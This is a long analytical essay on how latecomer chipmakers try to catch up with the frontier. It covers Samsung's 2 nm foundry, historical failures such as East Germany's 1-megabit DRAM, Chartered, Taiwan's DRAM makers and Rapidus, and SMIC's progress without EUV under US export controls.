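Samsung's announcements gave little sign of this. In October 2023 it reported a record quarter for new foundry orders and expected its plant in Taylor, Texas, to start operating in 2024, according to TechPowerUp (2023). The plant will now start in 2027. In October 2025 Samsung reported a record backlog, according to Asia Economy's *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics*, but its foundry revenue fell 3.9 percent that year to $12.6 billion. A backlog is work that customers have ordered but not yet received, and much of it may be years away.

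Market share shows the decline better. The table gives TrendForce's estimates, taken from Asia Economy (for 2023 and 2024), TrendForce (2025), and Moon (2026), *Why TSMC’s capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung’s foundry*.

| Quarter | Samsung's share of foundry sales | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 9.3% | 64.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 6.8% | 71% |
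| Second quarter of 2026 | 5.9% | 72.5% |

Samsung's quarterly foundry sales fell only about 14 percent between the first and third rows, from $3.69 billion to $3.18 billion. Its share nearly halved because the market grew much larger and TSMC took most of the growth. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, reports that Samsung's share slipped from 6.9 to 6.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while TSMC's reached 75 percent. SMIC was not far behind Samsung, at about 5 percent.

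### 2 nm in 2026

Samsung was also early at 2 nm. It had begun mass production by October 2025, and its Exynos 2600 phone processor went on sale in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect a device with a TSMC 2 nm chip until the third quarter.

Yields have improved a lot since then. Unnamed industry insiders told the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz that Samsung's 2 nm yield was about 30 percent in mid-2025, above 50 percent in January 2026 and close to 60 percent in late September (relayed in 鲍, *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*). Doubling the yield from 30 to 60 percent halves the cost of a working chip. If TSMC's yield is around 70 percent, the midpoint of 陳's range, a working chip would now cost Samsung only about 17 percent more than it costs TSMC, other things being equal.

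The gap would be wider for AI accelerators, which are much larger than phone processors. If defects fall on the wafer at random,

yield of a larger chip = (yield of the smaller chip)^(ratio of their areas).

The reported yields are probably for phone processors. If so, for a chip four times as large, Samsung's yield would fall from 60 percent to 13 percent and TSMC's from 70 percent to 24 percent, making Samsung's cost per working chip nearly twice TSMC's. Designers reduce this problem by building in spare circuits, but a respectable yield on a phone chip doesn't mean that a foundry is ready for the most valuable orders. The Exynos 2600 also used more power than Qualcomm's latest processor on the same tasks in some tests. Samsung says chips made with a second version of the process will use 25 percent less power, and it planned to start making phone chips with that version by the end of 2026.

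Several large customers are interested in Samsung. Tesla has a $16.5 billion contract that runs to 2033, according to Samsung's quarterly filing (reported in 박 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*). Spread over about eight years, that is roughly $2 billion a year, or a sixth of Samsung's 2025 foundry revenue. Samsung expected its number of 2 nm projects to more than double in 2026 (권 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*), but a major customer's new 2 nm product will not enter mass production until the second half of 2027. Broadcom has held talks with Samsung, and Amazon and Google were reported in December to be considering Samsung too (Lee 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*).

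TSMC's lack of spare capacity explains much of this interest. Lee Jong-hwan, an engineering professor whom Moon quotes, says that customers now have to ask who else can make a chip when they need it. Samsung has raised some prices by up to 15 percent, and its 4 nm line in Pyeongtaek is full. Some of the work on that line comes from Samsung's own memory business, which needs a logic chip at the base of each memory stack used in AI systems. Samsung benefits here from being strong in both businesses, though this benefit took twenty years to become important.

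By industry estimates, Samsung's foundry business has lost money since 2022. In July 2026, a Samsung executive said the business could return to profit in the near term, according to the DIGITIMES report *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (Chen, 2026).

Lack of money can't explain why Samsung trails TSMC in contract chipmaking. Its chip division, which is nearly all memory, made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baburajan (2026), in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*. That is twice what Samsung invested in chip plants and equipment in the first nine months of the year. In a 2023 Asia Economy review, the reporter Kim blamed weaknesses in capacity, yield and the ready-made circuit designs that a foundry offers its customers. These problems make one another worse, because a foundry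 with fewer customers gets less practice and has less reason to add capacity.

### Being early and being ahead

| Generation | How Samsung was early | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | Volume production at least six months before TSMC | Apple split its 2015 orders, then returned to TSMC |
| 7 nm | Early use of EUV | TSMC was already in volume without it |
| 3 nm | First with gate-all-around transistors | Low yields, and customers left |
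| 2 nm | Phone chip on sale before TSMC's | Yield near 60 percent by September 2026, with a market share of about 6 percent |

Judged by the start of production, Samsung caught up with TSMC three times, in 2014, 2022 and 2025. If competitive yields are also required, probably only 2014 counts. Samsung leads the memory market, but after 21 years it still does not lead the foundry market. Samsung and TSMC have both reached parity in logic and then lost it, so a forecast of when a latecomer will catch up should include a separate estimate of whether it will still be at parity a generation later.

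How discouraging this is for other latecomers depends on their goals. Samsung's foundry has been a disappointment as a business, but Samsung is also one of only three companies making 2 nm chips. It stayed that close to the frontier through years of foundry losses because profits from memory chips covered the losses. A government that wanted advanced chips for strategic reasons could also cover such losses, and might accept yields and prices that would drive Qualcomm away.

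## Attempts that failed, stalled or remain undecided

Samsung's foundry is at least still making chips at the frontier. Most latecomers never got there, and forecasters rarely mention them. Judging latecomers by the successes alone is a form of selection bias. The years that Japan, Samsung and TSMC took would be the same whether three attempts in four had worked or three in forty. An average of their times estimates how long catching up takes for those who manage it. The chance of managing it is a different number:

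chance of success = attempts that succeeded ÷ all attempts that have had time to succeed.

The famous cases supply only the top of this fraction.

Selection bias also affects explanations of success. *The Making of East Asia's Electronics Champions* (Cherif, Hasanov and Xie, 2021) studies Hitachi, Samsung, TSMC and Singapore's Chartered Semiconductor, and credits ambitious state goals, independent management, accountability for state support and willingness to adapt. This may be right, but a shared trait explains the winners' success only if losers tended to lack it, and some losers had very ambitious governments.

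China has already made one attempt that stalled. *Explaining Variations in Semiconductor Catch-up Strategies in China, Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan* (Rasiah, Kong and colleagues, 2008) reports that Chinese chip technology was close to world level before 1980, except in microprocessors, and fell behind between 1980 and 1995. The paper probably overstates how close China was before 1980, but measuring China's catch-up from 2000 or 2014 still leaves out an earlier attempt.

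It's hard to say what counts as an attempt, since a country that builds one plant for simple chips isn't aiming at the frontier. The cases below are also fairly well known, so they can't give a reliable failure rate. They are more useful for finding out what went wrong.

### East Germany and the Soviet Union under embargo

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies, including Japan, coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which listed goods that their companies could not freely sell to communist countries. The lists included advanced chips and the machines to make them. The Soviet bloc is therefore the closest precedent for China under the present controls.

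East Germany did not start late on integrated circuits. The physicist Werner Hartmann received an offer to lead its work on them in March 1961, just as the American company Fairchild was putting its first ones on the market, according to *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR* (Augustine, 2003). Other East German physicists also understood the principles.

East Germany then lost ground partly by choice. Erich Honecker, who took power in 1971, moved investment towards consumer goods. Museum für Kommunikation Berlin's *Es macht Klick* reports that the state halved the budget of its computer maker, Robotron, that year. The leadership changed its mind after Japanese companies began selling machine tools controlled by microprocessors, which threatened one of East Germany's best exports. *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014) recounts that the ruling party's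 Central Committee learned in 1977 that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics.

Like South Korea's, East Germany's original plan relied on Western licences. East Germany also hoped to share development with the Soviet Union. But CoCom tightened its export controls from the mid-1970s, and the Soviet military industry kept its chip technology secret even from its allies. East Germany turned to copying and smuggling, and the Stasi, its secret police, obtained embargoed hardware, software and production know-how, according to the archive site Stasi-Mediathek.

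East Germany succeeded in copying American processors, but slowly. It began making a clone of the Z80 in 1980, four years after the original. Its near-identical copy of Intel's 80286 came out in 1989, seven years after the original. Copying can't start until the original is on sale, so the lag is at least as long as the copying takes. The 80286 had about 134,000 transistors and the Z80 about 8,500, which helps explain why the second copy took longer.

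Smuggled machines caused East Germany more trouble than copied designs did. A chipmaking tool needs installation, adjustment, repairs and spare parts, and a company that buys one legally also gets help from the toolmaker's engineers. East Germany paid more than the market price and got no such support. West Germany's Siemens was also behind the leaders in memory chips, but it could buy a licence and ask for help.

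### The 1-megabit chip

The East German Politburo decided in February 1986 to develop a 1-megabit DRAM. The newspaper Jungle World reports that Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company, and Elektromat Dresden developed and built much of the equipment themselves, including lithography and etching tools. The Stasi agent Gerhardt Ronneberger also acquired embargoed chip designs from Toshiba, according to *Out of Sight*, a study of his career.

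On 12 September 1988, East German engineers presented a working 1M chip to Honecker. Samsung had got its first 1M chip working in July 1986, so by this measure East Germany was about two years behind a company that was about to reach the frontier. This looks like a success for a country that had been up to nine years behind in 1977.

Production figures give a very different impression. Marotz says that Toshiba had already been mass-producing 1M chips for two years and was developing a 4M chip. East Germany started pilot production only in 1989 and made about 50,000 of its 1M chips in total before reunification ended the programme. Even the older 256K chip never reached a sensible scale. Output was about 0.5 million chips per factory, when economical production needed around 120 million. The fixed costs of a fab fall on the chips it makes:

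fixed cost per chip = fixed costs ÷ working chips produced.

At 0.5 million chips instead of 120 million, each chip would have to carry 240 times as much of the same fixed costs.

A 64K chip cost 40 marks to make in East Germany, about nine times the 4.50 marks it cost in the West. Estimates for the 256K chip range from 15 to roughly 100 times the international average, and Marotz puts the cost of the 1M chip at 100 times that of its Western counterpart. These ratios are rough because the East German mark had no real market exchange rate, but the disadvantage seems to have grown as chips became more complex.

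East Germany's overall lag at the end of the 1980s is estimated at about four years for components and seven for computers. It may therefore have narrowed its gap in components somewhat, although *Out of Sight* concludes that Ronneberger's best successes made no difference to that gap. A four-year lag in what a country can make is also a poor measure of its progress if it can't produce in significant quantities.

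Espionage did help the wider economy. The economist Glitz estimates that without spying, East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger by the late 1980s. Most of the benefit came from a few valuable pieces of information, and it was greatest in industries already close to the West German level. Microelectronics was far behind, so it was poorly placed to benefit. The news site OODA Loop quotes Meyersson, who worked with Glitz, calling espionage "a way to keep up" and not a way to lead. The historian Macrakis adds that easy access to secrets discouraged East Germany from doing its own research.

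### How much was the embargo to blame?

Buthmann, who studied the Stasi's role at Carl Zeiss Jena, blames the embargo, the defects of the economic system and the Stasi's own security rules. The secrecy needed to hide smuggled equipment hindered the engineers who had to use it.

The embargo and the planned economy also made each other's effects worse. West German companies could import parts and specialise, and the country made only 20–30 percent of the microelectronic components it needed. East Germany, with some 16 million people, made 50 to 83 percent, depending on the estimate. Because East Germany tried to make everything from chips to computers, it made too few of each. Under central planning, a fab manager who lacked a part could not simply find another supplier, and a factory gained little from making a better chip than the plan required.

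A small population can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union had more people than the United States and also failed to reach the frontier. It had plenty of stolen technology to work from. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists microelectronics and the technology for producing them among what Soviet intelligence services collected in the West. But the Soviet Union was centrally planned and isolated too, so its failure doesn't help much to separate the effect of the embargo from that of central planning.

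China differs in most of these respects. It has a huge home market with companies competing for it. Its factories assemble much of the world's electronics, so chipmakers can find demanding customers at home. East Germany had no equivalent of IBM, which tested Hitachi's chips and found a fault. Chinese chipmakers also spent years legally buying foreign tools and hiring engineers trained abroad. East Germany's outcome is therefore much too pessimistic a forecast for China. It is more relevant to two narrower problems that China could share: keeping foreign machines running without the maker's help, and replacing many kinds of tools at once.

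### Latecomers that could buy what they needed

Chartered, Malaysia's fabs and Taiwan's DRAM makers faced no embargo.

| Attempt | Start | Support | Closest approach to the frontier | Main reasons for the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered Semiconductor, Singapore | 1987 | State ownership, later a shared process with IBM | 65 nm, in the mid-2000s | Too few customers and too little scale |
| Wafer plants in Malaysia | State laboratory in 1985, main fabs in the late 1990s | State investment and foreign technology | About 0.13 micron, after the leaders had moved on | Late entry and no systematic plan to catch up |
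| DRAM makers in Taiwan | 1989 to 1996 | State research, licences from foreign producers | About a generation behind | Dependence on licensors, small scale, the price collapse of 2007–2009 |

Chartered is the closest comparison to TSMC. Both started in 1987 as state-backed foundries in small, open economies where foreign chipmakers already had plants, and Chartered could buy the same machines. But according to Cherif and colleagues, Chartered went into decline and was sold in the late 2000s. The buyer, an Abu Dhabi state investor, merged it into GlobalFoundries in 2010, which gave up on 7 nm in 2018.

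Scale was probably the main reason Chartered fell behind TSMC. By 2006 TSMC was much larger, so it could spread the cost of each new process over far more wafers. Sharing the cost with IBM got Chartered to 65 nm, but other members of the alliance could then offer customers much the same process. State ownership may have made Chartered slower to adapt, but TSMC's largest founding shareholder was a government fund too.

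Malaysia started with more foreign chip companies than most latecomers. National Semiconductor opened an assembly plant in Penang in 1971, and Intel, AMD and Hewlett-Packard had arrived by 1976. Malaysian companies later also assembled chips. According to Rasiah and colleagues, the government named semiconductors a strategic industry in 1986 but never adopted a systematic policy for catching up. It did set up a state laboratory, MIMOS, and helped found two chipmakers, Silterra and 1st Silicon. MIMOS's wafer laboratory had closed by 2001, and Malaysia's assembly and test plants still imported nearly all their wafers.

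Malaysia is evidence that hosting foreign factories does not naturally lead to making advanced chips. South Korea and Taiwan also began with foreign-owned assembly plants, but Samsung had a rich parent group, and Taiwan had an institute that trained engineers on a complete process before the institute founded companies. Malaysia bought fabs when leading ones already cost more than a billion dollars, and it had no large local customer or plan for moving to the next generation of technology.

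Taiwan's DRAM makers are the most surprising case, because they had the same government and universities as TSMC. Texas Instruments and the computer maker Acer set up a joint venture in 1989. ITRI's project on processes below 1 micron led to Vanguard in 1994, and Powerchip, Nanya and ProMOS followed within a few years. Most licensed their processes from foreign DRAM makers such as Mitsubishi, Siemens and IBM.

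Licensing got these companies into production quickly, as it had for Samsung. But Samsung designed its own chips from the 1M generation on, while most of the Taiwanese companies went back to a foreign partner for each new process. A licensor has little reason to hand over a process before using it, so the licensee stays behind and also pays royalties. When DRAM prices fell below cost in 2007 and 2008, the Taiwanese makers and some of their partners had huge losses. Nanya's German partner, Qimonda, went bankrupt in 2009, and Powerchip's Japanese partner, Elpida, followed in 2012. In 2009 the Taiwanese government tried to merge the industry into one company with its own technology, but the plan collapsed. Vanguard had already left DRAM to become a foundry, and Nanya survived as a small producer.

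Taiwan had one major success in foundries and several disappointments in memory chips, at the same time and with some of the same people. Forecasters should therefore be careful about concluding that Taiwan as a whole, or memory as a whole, succeeded.

### Rapidus

Japan's attempt to make 2 nm chips is close to an experiment on how much access to foreign technology can achieve by itself. Most chips made in Japan are of the 12–40 nm generations, according to *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025). Rapidus, founded in 2022 by eight companies including Toyota, Sony and NTT, is trying to go straight to 2 nm. It has a licence for IBM's 2 nm technology and can buy EUV machines from ASML.

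Rapidus also has a great deal of public money. *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (TechNews, 2026) puts the total at 2.6 trillion yen (about $16 billion) in June 2026, after the state added another 150 billion yen. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at more than 2.35 trillion yen. Without adjusting for inflation, the larger sum is almost 90 times the subsidy for the VLSI project of the 1970s, which helped five companies that were already near the frontier.

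Rapidus produced early results quickly. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) notes that the company started its pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025. It had working 2 nm transistors that July, about three years after its founding.

Rapidus has found it harder to turn transistors into circuits. Reports in November 2026 said that it had missed a summer target for working SRAM, the fast memory built into every advanced processor, and that its yields were improving slowly. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, considered the 2027 production target at risk. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors that must match closely, and a processor contains many millions of cells. If one cell in a million is faulty, a block of a million cells has only about a 37 percent chance of being perfect. Designers add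 spare cells to compensate, but making working SRAM is still much harder than making a handful of good transistors. Even a working prototype is weak evidence that a chip can be mass-produced, as Honecker's sample chip showed.

On 3 December 2026, Rapidus postponed production of its high-performance chips for AI data centres to the year ending March 2029 or later, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). It had planned to start making them between October 2027 and March 2028, along with standard chips for products such as cars and robots. It still expects to start making the standard chips in that period.

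The delay comes from the process design kit, the package of rules and models that customers need to design a chip for a particular fab. Faisal reports that the standard kit should be ready in early 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028. Rapidus attributes the delay to rising demands from customers. That is plausible, since AI chips have changed quickly, but the SRAM reports suggest that the process itself is also behind.

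Demand is uncertain too. In July 2026 Rapidus had 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). The high-performance chips are the most likely to bring large orders, so production in early 2028 will probably be small. Rapidus wants positive operating cash flow by the year ending March 2030, and the delay makes that harder. The government says it will keep supporting the company until it can support itself.

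Even if Rapidus keeps to its new schedule, it will not reach parity at 2 nm, because it would be at least two years behind Samsung, which had begun 2 nm production by October 2025. Starting 2 nm production less than six years after its founding would still be very fast. TSMC took twelve years from its founding to reach parity, even though it started with a working plant.

Rapidus's licence from IBM is less complete than the one Taiwan bought from RCA in 1976. RCA sold a process that it ran in its own factory. IBM developed its 2 nm technology in a research laboratory and gave up its chip factories in 2015, so it can't show Rapidus how to run the process at high volume. Rapidus has to work that out with its toolmakers and its own engineers.

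If Rapidus reaches good yields by about 2029, it would suggest that modern tools, a licensed process and enough money can replace much of the experience that TSMC and Samsung built up over decades. China's loss of access to such tools and licences would then look like a bigger handicap. If Rapidus fails, the lesson for China is less clear, because SMIC, China's largest foundry, lacks EUV but has years of practice in volume production and many customers at home, both of which Rapidus lacks. Failure would show that EUV and a licence aren't enough to catch up, but not that a chipmaker can catch up without them.

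## SMIC and the export controls on China

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, started much as TSMC did, with foreign tools, borrowed processes and engineers trained elsewhere. Richard Chang, who had built fabs for Texas Instruments for two decades, founded it in April 2000, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's chip champion*. He recruited many of its engineers and senior managers from Taiwan, especially from TSMC. Its early funding was also international. Its first plant, in Shanghai, began commercial production in early 2002.

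### The narrow gap of 2002

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a study by the US Congress's audit office, found that China's manufacturing gap with the United States had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. In 1986 China's best fabs made chips with 5-micron features, while American fabs were at 1 micron. By 2001 China had reached 0.18 micron and the United States 0.13 micron. If that trend had continued, China would have drawn level within a few years.

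GAO compared the finest features that the best fabs could make, which is a poor guide to how many such chips they produced. SMIC was still only planning to make 45,000 wafers a month at 0.18 micron. TSMC had been making that generation since 1999, so SMIC was about three years behind in volume production. GAO's follow-up, *Export Controls* (2008), has the same weakness. It put China one generation behind because SMIC could make 65 nm chips when American companies were making 45 nm ones. But 82 percent of China's capacity in 2006 was for chips four to seven generations old, and SMIC did not make 65 nm chips in volume until about 2009.

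China also couldn't repeat the step that had closed the gap, replacing old domestic production lines with imported ones. Foreign companies or investors owned all or part of its eight newest major fabs in 2002. Importing lines moves a country forward several generations at once, to whatever its suppliers are selling, but after that it has to develop or license each new generation as fast as the leaders do. SMIC acquired memory-chip know-how from Germany's Infineon in 2006 and licensed IBM's 45 nm process in December 2007. It had working 45 nm wafers within a year (SMIC, 2008) but needed roughly three more years to reach volume production.

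SMIC could not afford to keep up with the leading chipmakers. Its 2009 annual report, *Form 20-F*, shows a loss in every year from 2005 to 2009, about $1.6 billion in total. It cut its spending on plant and equipment from $873 million in 2005 to $217 million in 2009, when TSMC spent about $2.7 billion. TSMC had also sued SMIC, alleging that it stole intellectual property by hiring former TSMC employees. SMIC booked a $270 million charge for litigation in 2009, and its founder, Richard Chang, stepped down three days after the settlement, according to the South China Morning Post's *SMIC founder in timely comeback as his new China fab ramps up*. Samsung had used profits from televisions and telephones to keep building through its losses in the 1980s, but SMIC had no parent company with other profits to draw on.

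### SMIC's lag, generation by generation

| Generation | TSMC in volume | SMIC in volume | SMIC's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 micron | 1999 | 2002 | 3 years |
| 0.13 micron | 2002 | About 2004 | 2 years |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years |
| 40–45 nm | 2009 | About 2012 | 3 years |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 14–16 nm | 2015 | Late 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 (N+1) or 2023 (N+2) | 4 to 5 years |
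| Denser 7 nm class (TSMC's N6, SMIC's N+3) | Late 2020 | Late 2025 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not by December 2026 | More than 6 years |

The dates for SMIC's processes down to 28 nm are accurate only to within about a year. Its last three processes are named N+1, N+2 and N+3, counting onwards from 14 nm, according to SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). Xie rated the performance of China's logic chips as equivalent to 7 nm and 5 nm, but laboratories that have cut the chips open rate them lower. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

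The table overstates SMIC's progress, because some of what it counts as volume production was tiny. SMIC's 2020 prospectus dates 14 nm production to the last quarter of 2019, when those chips brought in 57 million yuan (about $8 million), or 0.29 percent of the year's revenue. At $4,000 a wafer, the price TSMC once charged for its advanced chips, that revenue would equal about 2,000 wafers. SMIC was also still selling 28 nm chips at a loss four years after it began making them.

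SMIC's progress sped up after October 2017, when it hired Liang Mong-song, formerly of TSMC and Samsung, as co-chief executive. It reached 14 nm two years later. Shilov (2019), in *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019*, relayed media reports that 95 percent of SMIC's 14 nm chips worked even before mass production. That figure is remarkably high for a new process and may refer to test chips.

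SMIC's lag has grown from two or three years to about five for the generations it has reached. It is further behind now than this suggests, because TSMC has since introduced its 5, 3 and 2 nm generations. SMIC has not reached parity in the twenty-six years since its founding, whereas TSMC took twelve.

### Controls before 2018

For most of that time, export controls did little to hold SMIC back. According to GAO, US officials tried in practice to keep China two generations, or three to four years, behind. But they approved most licence applications, including 1,466 for chipmaking equipment and materials in fiscal years 2002 to 2007. From 2007 they let a few vetted companies, including SMIC, import some controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment. SMIC lagged by about as much as the officials wanted, but its finances are enough to explain the lag.

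Other governments didn't share the American aim. In 1998 the United States refused to let the American company Emcore sell an advanced deposition machine to a Chinese research institute, but Aixtron, a German company, sold the institute an equivalent machine. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom in 1996, gave its members no power to block one another's sales.

### The controls since 2018

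According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the United States began trying to tighten controls on advanced chips in 2018. The table lists the measures that affected SMIC most. "Immersion scanners" are lithography machines that use immersion DUV.

| Date | New restriction | What SMIC could still buy, service or use |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, under American pressure, let ASML's licence to ship SMIC an EUV machine lapse | Every immersion scanner, all other types of tool, and full service |
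| December 2020 | The United States put SMIC on its Entity List, so suppliers needed licences for American goods. Officials would normally refuse items needed only for 10 nm and below | American tools that also served older generations, under licence; most Dutch and Japanese tools; everything already installed |
| October 2022 | Suppliers needed licences, which officials would normally refuse, to send American tools and parts to Chinese-owned fabs making logic chips at 14–16 nm and below. "US persons" could not support those fabs without a licence | American tools for older generations; immersion scanners; service by people who were not US persons; parts in stock |
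| July 2023 | Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Tools outside the list, and listed ones if Japan approved |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands required licences for ASML's newer immersion scanners | Older immersion scanners; some newer ones until the end of 2023, under licences already granted |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | The United States, and then the Netherlands, brought two older immersion models under licensing | The older models for mature production, under licence; installed scanners, with service increasingly dependent on licences |
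| December 2024 | The United States controlled 24 more types of tool and covered some foreign-made tools going to named SMIC fabs | Tools for older generations at fabs not named; Dutch and Japanese tools that those governments allowed; Chinese tools |
| November 2026 | The United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | No direct change to SMIC's access to tools |

Shilov reported in February 2019 that SMIC was developing a 7 nm process that would use EUV. Because SMIC lost access to EUV, it had to make its 7 nm chips with immersion scanners, which it could still buy.

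The Entity List restricted SMIC less than its wording suggests. Few tools are needed only for making chips at 10 nm and below, because machines for etching, deposition and cleaning often work at 28 nm too. Between November 2020 and April 2021, US officials approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, although companies don't necessarily ship everything a licence allows. The listing still hurt SMIC, which told shareholders in its 2020 annual report that it had been forced to change its mix of customers and production, at extra cost.

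The October 2022 rules were much stricter, but SMIC was already shipping 7 nm chips by that summer. The rules restricted "US persons" from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, and the term covered American companies as well as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they worked. US toolmakers quickly withdrew their engineers from those fabs. East Germany had faced a more severe version of this problem when it ran foreign machines without the maker's help. SMIC's version was milder because it had bought its machines legally, had years of practice with them, and could still get service from some foreign suppliers.

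Japan's rules took effect nine months after the American ones of October 2022, and the Dutch rules nearly eleven months after. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily before and after those dates. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's machine sales. Much of this equipment was for older generations of chips, and not all of it went to SMIC. But a scanner bought for 28 nm chips can also print layers of a 7 nm chip, and foreign officials find it hard to check which chips a machine in China is making. SMIC can probably run its installed machines for years, but they will wear out, and to expand it needs either more export licences or Chinese-made replacements.

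In 2025 the United States barred sales of much American chip-design software to China, then lifted the ban less than two months later. Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, still couldn't buy the software. The November 2026 rule concerned computing power. In *是时候重估中芯国际了*, a Chinese commentary on SMIC's value to investors, Eastland (2026) expects the rule to push Chinese technology companies towards domestic chips, which would bring SMIC more orders but no better machines.

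### Fine patterns without EUV

A lithography machine's optics limit how closely it can print lines in a single exposure:

smallest line spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

Spacing here is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. Immersion scanners use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so at a demanding k of 0.28 they can print lines every 80 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so they can print lines about every 33 nm even at an easier k of 0.4.

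SMIC's finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured the spacing in a Kirin 9030 chip and reported it in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026). An immersion scanner can't print wires this close together directly, so the fab has to build up the pattern in stages.

One method splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones. The fab prints and etches the first, then coats the wafer again and prints the second in the gaps. SMIC exposes some layers up to four times, according to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Every exposure must line up with the others to within a few nanometers, or wires will touch each other or miss their connections.

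In the other method, the fab prints widely spaced lines and coats their sides with a thin film. It then etches away the original lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each one. Repeating the process gives four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart and ends with transistor fins 32 nm apart. The most closely spaced wires also need this quadrupling, while the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only doubling. The printed lines and the film set the spacing, but the fab still needs extra exposures to cut the lines to length.

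All this adds deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection steps, and each step can ruin chips. If a fab adds 100 steps to a 500-step process, and each step leaves 99.9 percent of chips unharmed, the yield falls from 61 to 55 percent. Each working chip then costs about 10 percent more, before counting the cost of the extra steps. Small errors also carry over from one stage to the next. Ahmad and Wagner found that wires in the finest layer of the Kirin 9030 varied in width between 21.5 and 24 nm.

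Repeated exposure also takes up scanner time:

wafers per month = exposures the fab's scanners can make per month ÷ exposures per wafer.

If the average wafer needs twice as many exposures, the same scanners can process only half as many wafers. This matters more to SMIC than to TSMC, because TSMC can order more scanners, while export controls limit SMIC's ability to do so.

The export controls did not make 7 nm production impossible, as TSMC had shown by starting its own without EUV in 2018. heise reports a claim that SMIC's N+2 process closely copies that TSMC process. With N+3, SMIC went further without EUV than TSMC had, since TSMC's comparable N6 process uses EUV for some layers.

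### What SMIC can make, and how much

By Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, SMIC's N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimeter, slightly more than TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million but 38 percent fewer than Intel's 18A. Its transistor fins are also taller and narrower than TSMC's. Such fins are difficult to make, which suggests skill in manufacturing.

The finished chip is less impressive. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Some of the difference comes from Huawei's designs, but Apple also benefits from TSMC's newer processes.

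N+3 was still SMIC's most advanced known process in late 2026. That October, Bùi reported in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that Huawei's next phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gets more out of N+3 by bonding an N+3 chip to an N+2 chip. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes they used. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV. It would need the quadruple method on more layers, and they expect it to be harder, slower and more expensive than the step to N+3.

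SMIC doesn't publish yields for these processes. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC planned to charge 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm chips, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper put the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at close to 40 percent, up from about 20 percent. These yield figures are estimates from unnamed people. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expected low yields if SMIC used N+3 for data-centre chips, which are much larger than phone processors. Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI accelerator, uses the older N+2.

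SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Its fabs were running at 97.3 percent of capacity. But most of this business is in older generations of chips. Eastland calculates that SMIC received an average of about $2,174 per 12-inch wafer in the first half of 2026, while TSMC received about $8,940. These averages cover all products, so they don't show what a 7 nm wafer costs SMIC to make.

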